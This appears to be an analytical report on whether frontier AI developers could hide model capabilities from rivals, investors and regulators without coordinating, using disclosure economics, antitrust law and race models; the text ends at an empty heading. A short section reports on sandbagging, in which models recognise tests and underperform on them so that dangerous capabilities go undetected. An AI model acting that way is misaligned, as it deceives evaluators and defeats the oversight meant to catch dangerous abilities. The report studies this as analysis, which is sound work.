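# Can organisations conceal AI capabilities through incentives alone, without coordination?

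## What would it mean to conceal an AI capability without coordination?

Capability concealment means leaving outsiders with a lower or vaguer estimate of what an AI model can do than its developer has. The companies best placed to do this are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each knows more about its own models than anyone outside does, and each deals with competitors, investors and officials who would act differently if they knew as much. These companies could agree to keep quiet, but they could also do so without an agreement if each found silence to be in its own interest. Whether they could hide much this way, or for long, depends first on what counts as concealment and what counts as coordination.

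### How a developer learns what its model can do

After training a general-purpose model, a developer has to look for its abilities, because nobody writes them in by hand. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, which the developer's computers adjust until it predicts its training data well. Its abilities also keep changing after this initial training ends. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from "post-training", which includes refining a model for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power on each answer.

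Capability evaluation is the formal part of the search, in which the developer gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of AI research tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of software engineering tasks. Such tests can be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer's best estimate of a capability is therefore often a range, which honest people can describe in stronger or weaker words.

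Developers also learn about a model's capabilities from internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too. Staff who work with a model every day on code and experiments learn things that no benchmark measures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic used the model widely in-house during the later stages of its development, and reported that it made staff four times as productive on average.

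Outsiders learn about a developer's AI capabilities and their risks mainly through documents that the developer writes. A system card accompanies a new model and covers its tests, abilities and risks. A risk report appears periodically and covers the risks of all the developer's models, including internal ones. Regulators also receive filings that the public mostly does not see. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, call for confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Charnock and colleagues point out that system cards can miss internal work that isn't tied to a particular release, such as continuing AI research. Anyone can test a model once it is public, but before then outsiders depend on the developer's documents, leaks, and the few independent evaluators whom companies let in.

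### A scale of concealment

A developer can keep outsiders in the dark to very different degrees. From the mildest step to the gravest:

1. **Not releasing a model.** Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before the company released it.
2. **Announcing it late.** OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, by its own account, and announced the model in March 2023.
3. **Leaving details out.** OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave test scores but withheld the model's size, its hardware and the computing power that went into training it.
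4. **Understating.** A developer's public description of a capability is weaker than its own best estimate. Suppose that a model can work unaided for a day and the company's report mentions only tasks of an hour or two.
5. **Stating a falsehood.** A developer whose tests have shown that a model can break into well-defended networks tells a regulator that they showed nothing of the kind.

The examples of understatement and falsehood are hypothetical. Charnock and colleagues likewise treat understatement as a possibility, saying that a developer could play down the risks of its internal models if no outside party can check its reports.

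A company can withhold a model without concealing its capabilities. Before Anthropic released Mythos, it published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a large jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Outsiders could not use the model, but they knew roughly what it could do, so a rival or a defence ministry could plan accordingly. A company can also sell a model while saying little about its more alarming abilities, leaving customers and researchers to discover them.

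A company that understates a capability or lies about it also takes a greater risk than one that reports late or omits details, because it leaves a written statement that someone could disprove. Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, partly because regulators could later hold such statements against them. This deterrent is weaker when discovery is unlikely, which may be the case for a model used only inside the company.

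### Four audiences

A developer's words reach four audiences, and the company may want each of them to believe something different.

Rivals can copy what they learn, or speed up because of it. Charnock and colleagues note that even the share of computing power a company gives to internal models could reveal its research strategy, and that a sudden rise in that share might push competitors to accelerate. Investors and customers pay for ability, so a company will usually want them to think its models are strong. Regulators can order delays and safeguards, so a company wants them to think its models are under control, and admitting that a model runs for long stretches without human review invites scrutiny. Foreign states may try to steal a model or get around its protections, and a precise account of the company's security would help them.

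A developer whose model is very good at finding flaws in software would like customers to know about this ability and rivals not to know how it came about. It would like to tell regulators everything about the safeguards and foreign intelligence services nothing. A single public statement can't do all this, because all four audiences read it, but private channels can. Charnock and colleagues recommend, for the sake of safety, giving the public a general summary and giving regulators and trusted evaluators the sensitive detail. Concealment therefore has to be defined relative to an audience, since a capability missing from a system card may be described in a confidential filing. Saying nothing doesn't avoid the problem either, because an audience may read silence as bad news, and that inference can push almost everyone into disclosing, a process economists call unravelling.

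### Degrees of coordination

Explicit agreement is the plainest form of coordination. Competitors negotiate, and each promises something. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a safety proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which AI developers would notify one another whenever they discovered dangerous capabilities in a model. They would all then pause work on similar models and publish no related research. A contract to do this would be, in part, an explicit agreement to withhold information.

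*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) defines tacit collusion as the ability of oligopolists, the few large sellers in a concentrated market, to coordinate without explicit agreement and so increase their profits at consumers' expense. Each firm could gain by competing harder, but according to the economics consultancy Oxera (2018), the prospect of retaliation deters it. Often that retaliation is just the other firms going back to ordinary competition. An AI developer in this position would profit from announcing a breakthrough today, but would hold back for fear of setting off a round of announcements that left every company worse off, itself included.

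In parallel conduct, competitors behave alike because they face similar circumstances, and each would do the same without any threat from the others. A developer that omits its training methods so that rivals cannot copy them is protecting its own property. If five developers do this, the industry is silent about its methods even though nobody arranged it. In principle, one can distinguish parallel conduct from coordination by asking whether a company would still keep quiet if its rivals could not punish it for speaking.

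In practice, outsiders see only the matching behaviour, and American courts have had to decide what they may infer from it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main law against cartels, forbids a "contract, combination, or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Justice Souter's opinion for the US Supreme Court in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) set out how much a plaintiff must allege. Telephone and internet subscribers had sued the regional companies formed in the break-up of AT&T, claiming that they had conspired to hamper new competitors and to stay out of one another's territories. Their evidence was mostly that the companies had acted alike.

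The Court held that this was not enough. Souter, quoting an earlier case, wrote that the crucial question is whether the conduct comes from "independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express". Parallel conduct is as consistent with several firms each pursuing a sensible strategy as it is with a conspiracy, and the trial judge had found that each company's resistance to newcomers made sense as a defence of its own territory. A complaint therefore needs facts that point to a prior agreement. Both sides accepted that a complex and unprecedented change in pricing would qualify if several competitors made it at the very same time for no other discernible reason. By analogy, five developers who all keep their training methods out of their system cards would look independent, but they would not if they all dropped the same hacking test in the same week with no reason of their own.

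Law and economics define coordination slightly differently. Firms in a concentrated market may recognise their shared interests and take account of one another's likely responses, and Souter repeated the rule that this is not unlawful in itself. Much of what economists call tacit collusion can therefore escape the Sherman Act. A company that stays silent because it fears retaliation may be acting legally and still be coordinating. Its silence is uncoordinated only if it would make sense for the company without that threat.

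Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a developer raises little antitrust concern if it pauses its work independently, with no express or implied agreement. An independent decision to say nothing about a capability should raise no more concern. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share information under a voluntary arrangement, and Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. An openly announced arrangement for sharing safety information is weak evidence of a plot to hide capabilities, but it does mean that nobody can assume the companies act independently. One reason to doubt a secret pact is that the companies fear antitrust law. Felstead argues that this fear deters them even from joint safety work that would probably survive a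 legal challenge.

### Secrecy inside one company

In this report, "coordination" means coordination between companies. Secrecy within a single company always takes some coordination. Managers give instructions, employees sign confidentiality agreements, and only some staff get access to a model. *Secrecy at Work* (Stanford University Press) uses the phrase "hidden architecture" for the boundaries and connections that secrecy creates within an organisation. If this internal coordination counted, no company could ever conceal anything without coordination, and the answer to the report's question would be no by definition.

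Some information stays hidden even though no manager has ordered it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the official report on Challenger had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers". In the archives she found people following their organisation's procedures. Her chapter in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (NASA, 2006) explains the losses partly by what she calls structural secrecy, the way an organisation's structure conceals the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight.

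Flight after flight, engineers examined damage to the space shuttle's seals and heat tiles, and came to regard both kinds as an acceptable risk. Top administrators and safety officials depended on the engineers' project groups for information, so they received the same reassuring conclusion, which the formal review before each launch then ratified. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently, and it too relied on the engineers to say which problems were serious.

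An AI company divides its work in similar ways. One team may see a model do something surprising during an experiment, a second runs the official tests, and a third drafts the system card from the test results. The system card then leaves out something that some employees know, although nobody decided to omit it, and outsiders can't distinguish this from deliberate concealment. The comparison with the shuttle is imperfect because its engineers had grown used to a defect, while an AI company has strong commercial reasons to notice a new ability. It fits best when the ability is dangerous and has no obvious customer.

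### When the model itself underperforms

Sandbagging is when a model performs below its real ability on a test without its developer intending it to. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before deployment. Recognising a test makes sandbagging possible, but is not itself sandbagging. When a model sandbags, its developer underestimates its abilities and unknowingly misinforms outsiders. The developer has not concealed anything, because it has told them what it believes.

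The cases overlap when a company suspects that its tests understate a model's capabilities. If it publishes the scores but not the suspicion, it is leaving details out. It may also prefer not to investigate closely. Charnock and colleagues cite a concern from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, in case they had to disclose what they found. A company could avoid close testing of capabilities for the same reason, and would then have no better estimate than the one it published.

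### A weak claim and a strong claim

Two claims about uncoordinated concealment are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that companies, each for its own reasons, withhold details about their models and delay news of them by months. This requires only that each company benefit from silence for a while, and it leaves evidence outsiders can look for, such as redacted passages or a long gap between a model's first internal use and its announcement.

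The strong claim is that a major capability could stay unknown to outsiders for years. Silence would have to remain in the interest of those who knew, even as employees changed jobs, regulators asked questions and competitors came close to the same discovery. This claim is also harder to test, because outsiders can't observe a secret that is still being kept. The evidence for or against it has to come indirectly from how long past secrets lasted before they were revealed, what led to their being revealed, and how far internal models have been ahead of what the public knew.

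## Why does silence not always give a company away?

Silence protects a company only if its audience fails to work out what the silence means. Economists have studied this since the early 1980s, mostly for companies deciding what to tell their shareholders. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who may leave out facts about a product but may not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year. If this argument held for AI developers, none of them could conceal a capability by keeping quiet. Later economists looked for the conditions under which it fails. In most of their theories one company decides alone, so when it does stay silent, it does so without coordination.

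### How silence unravels

Suppose a company has measured the capability of its new AI model on a scale from 0 to 100. Investors don't know the score. They consider every score equally likely, and they value the company at the score they expect the model to have. The company wants the highest valuation it can get today. It can publish proof of the score or say nothing, but it cannot lie.

If no company published, investors would value each of them at 50, the average. Every company above 50 would then gain by publishing, and a company at 70 would gain 20. Once those companies have published, investors know that a silent company is below 50, and they value it at 25. Companies between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing too, so investors lower their value for a silent company to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on towards 0. These rounds don't have to actually happen, because investors and companies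 can both work out the result in advance.

Algebra gives the same answer in one step. Let T be the level below which companies stay silent, so that investors value a silent company at T/2. A company just below T is worth almost T if it publishes and T/2 if it doesn't, so it publishes. T = 0 is the only level at which no company wants to switch.

Vague claims don't help a company either. In Milgrom's example, a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much. By the same reasoning, investors would value a company that claims a capability of "at least 60" as if its capability were 60, so a company at 80 would do better to give the exact figure.

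The argument that silence gives a company away assumes that publishing is free, that the company can prove what it publishes, and that everyone knows it has measured its model. It also assumes that the audience is sceptical and that the company always gains from looking stronger. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) attributes the result to one condition: in any group that outsiders cannot tell apart, at least one member gains by standing out. When nobody gains that way, silence can last. In the paper's simplest example, if a buyer proves to a monopolist exactly how much a product is worth to her, the monopolist charges her that amount.

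AI developers have particular difficulty proving their claims. Milgrom noted that his model takes verification to an extreme, since the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Without any means of proof, every company would claim 100, and investors would ignore the claims and value every company at 50 again. A developer with a strong internal model may therefore lose less by keeping quiet than the basic argument implies, because few outsiders can test the model and investors might not have believed the developer's claims.

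### Why weak companies can stay silent

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a fixed cost of disclosure. The cost might be an auditor's fee, but his 2001 survey, *Essays on Disclosure*, calls the loss from revealing proprietary information arguably the most compelling reason for silence. Suppose companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing costs 10. If investors value silent companies at 50, only companies worth more than 60 gain by publishing. The rest average 30, so those above 40 publish next, and the average falls to 20. The process continues until only companies worth 20 or less are silent. Investors value these companies at their average of 10, and a company worth 20 would also be left with 10 after paying to publish, so it has nothing to gain. In general, the threshold T satisfies T − c = T/2, where c is the cost, so T = 2c. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure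 Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) gives the same formula for values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

In a second group of models, by Ronald Dye in 1985 and by Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, publishing is free again, but investors are unsure whether the company knows anything. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains the idea with a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result says nothing, and buyers can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. AI developers are sometimes in this position, since their tests for dangerous capabilities can also be inconclusive.

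Suppose that 50 of 100 companies have measured their AI models. The other 50 have to stay silent, and their average capability is 50. About 21 of the informed companies have a capability below 41, and the average capability of that group is about 21. Investors can't tell these two silent groups apart, so they value every silent company at about 41. An informed company at 41 therefore does equally well whether or not it publishes, and informed companies below that level hide among the uninformed. If investors are more confident that a company has measured its model, they value its silence less, and the threshold falls.

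Audiences may also be less sceptical of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments where a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they predicted this correctly. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

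Investors in AI companies get little feedback of this kind, since they may never learn what a silent developer knew. Professional investors also have more at stake and more time to think than players in a laboratory, so we can't infer from the experiment how far they misread silence. But even a moderate error would matter. Suppose that a quarter of investors infer nothing from silence and assume a capability of 50, that the rest are fully sceptical, and that the market value is the average of all their estimates. Companies with a capability below 20 would then stay silent.

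The table gives the results for these and some other values.

| Change to the basic model | Companies that stay silent by choice | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing costs 10 | Below 20 | 10 |
| Publishing costs 30 | Below 60 | 30 |
| Publishing costs 50 or more | All | 50 |
| Company is informed with probability 0.9 | Below about 24 | About 24 |
| Company is informed with probability 0.5 | Below about 41 | About 41 |
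| A quarter of investors take silence at face value | Below 20 | 20 |
| Half of investors take silence at face value | Below about 33 | About 33 |

Most of the companies that hide are weak. Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that when investors doubt whether a company is informed, an informed company above the average always publishes. The same is true when some investors are naive, because even the most naive value a silent company at 50, the average. A fixed cost of publishing can silence a strong company, but only if it silences nearly every other company too. At a cost of 49, companies above 98 still publish. In any of these models, a developer that has built something exceptional would be the last to stay silent.

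### When the strongest companies lose most

Smith reports that the fixed cost is commonly criticised because the harm from a disclosure ought to depend on what the company discloses. It does in Wagenhofer's 1990 model, where the company faces investors and an opponent who takes a harmful action if it believes the company is valuable enough. Suijs restates this model in a version that works with the same scale of capability.

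Let the opponent be a rival that responds to any company it believes to be at 80 or above, perhaps by copying its approach, and let the response cost the company 100. Companies above 80 now have a reason to hide, and so do weak companies, which would like investors to mistake them for strong ones. Call the highest of the weak silent companies d. The weak group runs from 0 to d and averages d/2, while the strong group covers the 20 points from 80 to 100 and averages 90. Investors value silence at the average over both groups, and a company at d must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so

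d = (d × d/2 + 20 × 90) / (d + 20),

which gives a value of about 43 for d.

No company would gain by changing its choice. A company at 95 is worth 43 if it stays silent, but would be worth −5 if it published, because it would lose 100. A company at 60 publishes because the rival would leave it alone and it would be worth 60 instead of 43. A company at 20 stays silent because investors then value it at 43. The rival leaves silent companies alone because it expects them to be at 43 on average, far below 80, even though nearly a third of them are above 80. The loss needn't be as large as 100, since a loss of about 57 is enough to make even a company at 100 prefer silence.

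Harm from disclosure that grows with the capability fits the concealment of strong AI much better than a fixed harm does. A modest improvement in how well a model answers customers' questions is unlikely to alarm anyone, and the developer wants buyers to hear about it. If the model can instead do much of a researcher's work, or break into well-defended networks, rivals, regulators and foreign states may all react. The harm from disclosure therefore rises steeply for the most capable models, which is necessary for the strongest companies to go silent.

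Small obstacles can also combine. Suijs adds a fixed cost of publishing to Wagenhofer's model and finds that every company may then stay silent, even when that cost is far below 50. Suppose that publishing costs 10, that the rival responds to any company that reveals a value above 55, and that its response costs the company 40. Investors value a silent company at 50. A company just below 55 would be worth about 45 after paying to publish, and a company at 100 would be worth 50 after both costs, so neither gains by publishing.

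Strong AI companies may not be able to hide so easily, because full disclosure is also a stable outcome in Wagenhofer's original model, as Suijs points out. In the example with a loss of 100, full disclosure is stable if everyone would assume that a silent company is at exactly 80, just strong enough to provoke the rival. Silence would then bring the same loss as publishing, so no company would gain by it. The same incentives can therefore produce an open industry or a secretive one, depending on what people would infer from silence.

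The model also assumes that the rival looks only at the average silent company and ignores the nearly one-in-three chance that a particular one is above 80. A rival that cared mainly about the worst case might respond to silence itself.

A strong company also needs weaker companies to hide among, and the best-known frontier developers have few. Suppose outsiders know from a company's past models, staff and computing power that its capability is between 70 and 100. Even if every such company stayed silent, the rival would expect an average of 85 and would respond. Silence would no longer protect the strongest, and the companies below 80 would publish to show that they were no threat. An obscure company with an unexpected breakthrough could hide more easily than Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. For these three, silence is more likely to conceal exactly what a model can do, or how it works,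 than that it is very capable.

Some strong companies may want their rivals to know how strong they are. Smith distinguishes news that makes competitors retreat from news that makes them expand. If a company shows that it has made great technical progress, competitors may decide that they can't catch up, so the same announcement pleases investors and discourages rivals. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* studies a company for which disclosure has both this benefit and a drawback. Learning that the company has become more efficient discourages its competitor, but the competitor can also use part of the disclosed knowledge to become more efficient itself. Whether an AI developer should keep quiet depends partly on how much a rival could copy from the announcement.

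Anthropic's early disclosure of Mythos Preview's hacking ability is some evidence against the secretive outcome, because the ability was high on the scale and likely to alarm several audiences. But one case can't show what companies do when they expect to lose more by disclosing.

### How a regulator should read silence

Silence should mean something different to a regulator. Suppose the scale now measures how dangerous an AI model is, and a regulator restricts each company in proportion to the danger it expects. Companies want to look safe. If all of them stay silent, the regulator expects 50, and every company below 50 publishes to get lighter treatment. The companies still silent average 75, so those between 50 and 75 publish too. The average rises to 87.5 and eventually to 100. A sceptical regulator would therefore assume that a silent company has the most dangerous model possible. Milgrom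 names a regulated firm dealing with a regulator as one application of his theory.

Companies can hide from a regulator for the same reasons they can hide from investors, but here the dangerous ones hide. If publishing hurts a company as much as seeming 10 points more dangerous, companies above 80 stay silent. If instead the regulator thinks a company is equally likely to have tested its model or not, companies that have tested and score above about 59 stay silent. A strong and dangerous capability can therefore stay hidden from a regulator who deals with the company alone, without the steep losses in Wagenhofer's model. An official's task is harder when they can't tell whether a developer has run a test than when they know the results exist.

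A legal duty to report dangers can also make silence less revealing. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a manager who risks heavy legal costs for hiding bad news. Because the market expects companies to report bad news, it takes silence as a sign that all is well, and managers have less need to prove good news. But companies with bad news can stay silent too, and in equilibrium they report it only some of the time. When the model includes a whistleblower who earns a reward for exposing concealment, some concealment remains however large the penalty, because the whistleblower would have no reason to investigate if nobody hid anything.

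One example is GlaxoSmithKline, a drug company that agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of Avandia, a diabetes drug. Four employees had told the government about two internal studies that the company had concealed. A rule that makes AI developers report dangerous capabilities could have a similar weakness, because officials would find a report of no dangerous capabilities reassuring whether or not the developer had been honest.

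### Two audiences with opposite wishes

When a company can speak only in public, its silence can leave both investors and regulators unsure whether it is weak or powerful. Investors should read silence as weakness and regulators should read it as danger, but weak companies keep quiet so that investors won't mark them down, and powerful ones keep quiet to avoid a regulator's restrictions. The arithmetic in Wagenhofer's model is the same if the opponent is a regulator instead of a rival, and the regulator orders a costly delay for any AI model above 80. Companies below 43 and above 80 stay silent, and neither audience can tell the two groups apart.

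A regulator can tell silent companies apart in ways that a rival cannot. It can announce that it will treat any silent company as if it were above 80. Silence would then lead to a delay anyway, so the companies below 80 would come forward to clear themselves, and only the powerful ones would remain silent. A regulator can also ask questions in private. A weak company could then prove to officials that it posed no danger without revealing its weakness to investors, and the regulator could identify the powerful ones even if the public learned nothing.

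The second audience might instead be a company thinking of entering the market. *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) considers an established firm that wants to impress investors without attracting a new competitor. By Smith's account, the firm discloses everything if the market already looks promising or entry is cheap, because the competitor will probably enter whatever the firm says and the firm may as well please its investors. Silence or partial disclosure becomes possible when prospects look poor or entry is expensive, because the firm's news could then determine whether the competitor enters. By this logic, an AI developer gains little by hiding good news from rivals who are already investing as fast as they can, and more by hiding that an approach works when everybody else has given up on it.

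Verrecchia also describes research on companies that can make claims without proof, where a company may be more credible when it addresses both investors and competitors than when it addresses investors alone. Exaggeration that impresses investors also provokes competitors, so the company has a reason not to exaggerate. Similarly, an AI developer's unproven claim about an internal model should be more credible if it could also attract regulators' scrutiny.

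Coordination can make companies more open. Smith describes a 1993 model by Masako Darrough in which two competing producers each learn something about demand for their products. They decide in advance whether to share what they learn, and then how much to produce. Each prefers to keep its information private, because a competitor that hears of strong demand will produce more. But if their products are different enough, both would earn more by agreeing to share. They stay silent because they have no agreement, although people usually suspect quiet industries of having one. If the two companies set prices instead of quantities, however, each chooses to disclose. If their information is about costs instead of demand, the results are reversed, so companies that set quantities disclose and those that set prices don't. Smith concludes that such predictions are very sensitive to assumptions, which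 also makes them difficult to test.

### What this predicts for AI developers

These models explain delay more easily than permanent silence. Verrecchia notes that the harm from revealing proprietary information can fade with time. In the fixed-cost model, a company at 40 stays silent while publishing costs 30, but publishes once the cost falls below 20. Doubt about whether a company knows its own capabilities should fade too. If the probability outsiders assign to a developer having finished its tests rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold below which it stays silent falls from about 41 to 24. A developer might therefore keep quiet for months about a capability that it will later advertise. For silence to last for years, the loss from disclosure would have to stay high, and outsiders would have to keep believing that silent companies are unremarkable. Both become less likely when rivals make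 the same discovery.

A company's reason for silence also affects how it responds when outsiders learn more. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) finds that when a company stays silent because disclosure is costly, giving investors more precise private information makes it less likely to disclose. When it stays silent because investors think it may have nothing to report, more precise information can make it more likely to disclose, because investors can better tell whether it is hiding something. If the same holds for AI, outside testing and leaks could lead some developers to disclose more and others to disclose less.

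Banerjee and colleagues also suggest how to tell the two situations apart. A company that blacks out part of a document evidently has the information and is probably withholding it because disclosure would hurt the business. In a developer's published report, a redacted passage is therefore better evidence of deliberate withholding than a missing topic, which might only mean that nobody ran the test. But the redaction doesn't show whether the hidden result is impressive, dangerous or merely useful to competitors.

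Silence about a powerful model makes sense if publishing would lose its developer 57 points of value on the scale of 100, but not if it would lose 20. No one can derive the actual loss from theory alone, because it depends on how quickly rivals could copy the capability, how much investors would pay to know about it, and what regulators and governments would do if they found out.

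## What does a developer gain by keeping a capability from its rivals?

An announcement can show rivals that something is possible, and sometimes also how to do it. How much a developer has to conceal depends on its competitive reason for secrecy. A developer that only wants to protect its methods can publish impressive test scores without explaining how it got them, but one that fears provoking its rivals may have to hide that the capability exists.

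### Protecting the method

GPT-4 is the best-known case of a company publishing results while withholding methods. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave scores on dozens of exams, including a simulated bar exam on which the model placed in about the top 10% of test takers, and described weaknesses such as the model's tendency to make up facts. It left out the architecture, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Either reason alone could explain the omission, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI's practice of presenting scores, safety information and limitations together influenced later releases across the industry.

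Outsiders tried to work out the methods from the results. In an attempt from the month of GPT-4's release, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) calculates that an ordinary model of the assumed size would have needed about 60 times as much training text as was available for GPT-3. The paper guesses, from this calculation and experience of using GPT-4, that the model was closer to a "mixture of experts", a design in which each input passes through only some parts of the network. OpenAI's report doesn't settle whether the guess was right. Even a correct guess would have left a competitor with most of the engineering still to do.

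Seeing the method itself helps far more. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares competition phases in which entrants could see the leading solutions with phases in which they could not. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many record-breaking entries over the same length of time. The figure probably doesn't carry over to frontier AI, because a contestant can reuse a published solution at once, while an AI company may need months and a lot of computing power to do the same.

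A developer that wants to keep a capability from its rivals has reason to hide how it achieved the capability, but it needs to hide the capability itself only when the result would reveal the method. For example, a company that announced it had matched its rivals with a tenth of their computing power would reveal that a much more efficient method exists. Even then, it could publish its score without disclosing how much computing power it used.

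### Keeping a head start

A model that can do part of a researcher's work helps its developer build the next model sooner. The developer can keep this advantage to itself by not letting rivals use the model. The developer needs to hide the model's existence only if rivals would speed up their own work if they knew about it.

A lead over rivals is valuable because there is a commercial reward for being first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that share the risk of an accident but compete for a commercial prize for leadership. In the model, laboratories develop AI faster than they would if they coordinated, because each counts only its own share of the danger and hopes to win the prize. If every finding reached every laboratory at once, each laboratory's incentives would match those of the group. Part of the incentive to race therefore depends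 on laboratories being able to keep findings private.

Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to slow down together. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to "pace the frontier" so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when profit-seeking companies would do this without government intervention. In its model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid the risk by both moving at speed g, but a firm that pulls ahead earns more and its rival earns less.

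Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag, L, between the time a firm develops a capability internally and the time it deploys it. The rival can't see the capability until then. A firm that secretly abandons the slow pace can run at full speed for a period L before its rival notices, and by then it has built a lead of

L × (1 − g).

If a firm that works safely advances at half of full speed and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival can then work at full speed too, but it can't catch up while the first firm does the same.

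Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low, firms can't sustain the slow pace however short the lag, and when it is high, they can sustain it however long the lag. At risks in between, they can sustain it only if the lag is below some limit. If the risk is constant once capabilities get ahead of safety, this limit starts at zero at the bottom of the middle range and grows without bound towards the top. A long lag can therefore leave both firms worse off, because neither can trust the other to hold back. The paper concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

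The model treats the lag as fixed, so it doesn't explain why a firm would choose to hide its progress for longer. It also assumes that an undeployed AI system creates no risk and doesn't speed up research. If internal systems do speed up research, the secret lead could be larger than L × (1 − g), and the firm would have more reason to hide it.

### Stopping rivals from training on a model's outputs

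A company can copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation. It doesn't need to know how the other developer produced those abilities. The other developer can make this harder by restricting who can use the model or how much of its reasoning they can see, without hiding that the model exists. Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview but restricted access to it, citing concern about cyberattacks. The restriction also left competitors with fewer outputs to train on.

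A developer can announce a result without giving away much training material. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal model solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Copies of the model working in parallel generated about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) on the problem. OpenAI published a write-up of the proof and a version that a computer can check, which together are a tiny fraction of that output. The risk that rivals will train on a model's outputs (distillation) is therefore a good reason to delay releasing the model, but a poor reason to conceal what it can do.

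### Not provoking rivals

Even a rumour of a rival's progress can make a company change its plans. OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. In mid-November 2022, rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to order one as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

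OpenAI worried about having the same effect on others. Before launching GPT-4, it asked forecasters with good track records how the launch might affect the race to develop AI. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. But OpenAI added that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet publicity, especially when people could easily use a new capability themselves. Keeping quiet should work better for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

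The Navier–Stokes proof also began with a rumour. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. It set its new internal model to work on all the open ones. A group of about 10,000 agents running at once solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI "were curious if ours could do it too" after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem.

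The rumour was exaggerated. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. An accurate announcement might have provoked OpenAI less than the rumour did, so a company that tries to keep a result secret but lets word of it slip can lose the benefit of secrecy and also provoke a rival more than an announcement would have.

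How much OpenAI learned from the rumour is in dispute. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether the company had pursued a research direction it learned about from the pair's work. OpenAI says it saw none of this work before publication and that the proofs differ significantly, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If OpenAI's account is right, just knowing that a problem had been solved was enough to direct a rival's effort, and only hiding the result completely would have prevented this.

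### When a safety warning speeds up a competitor

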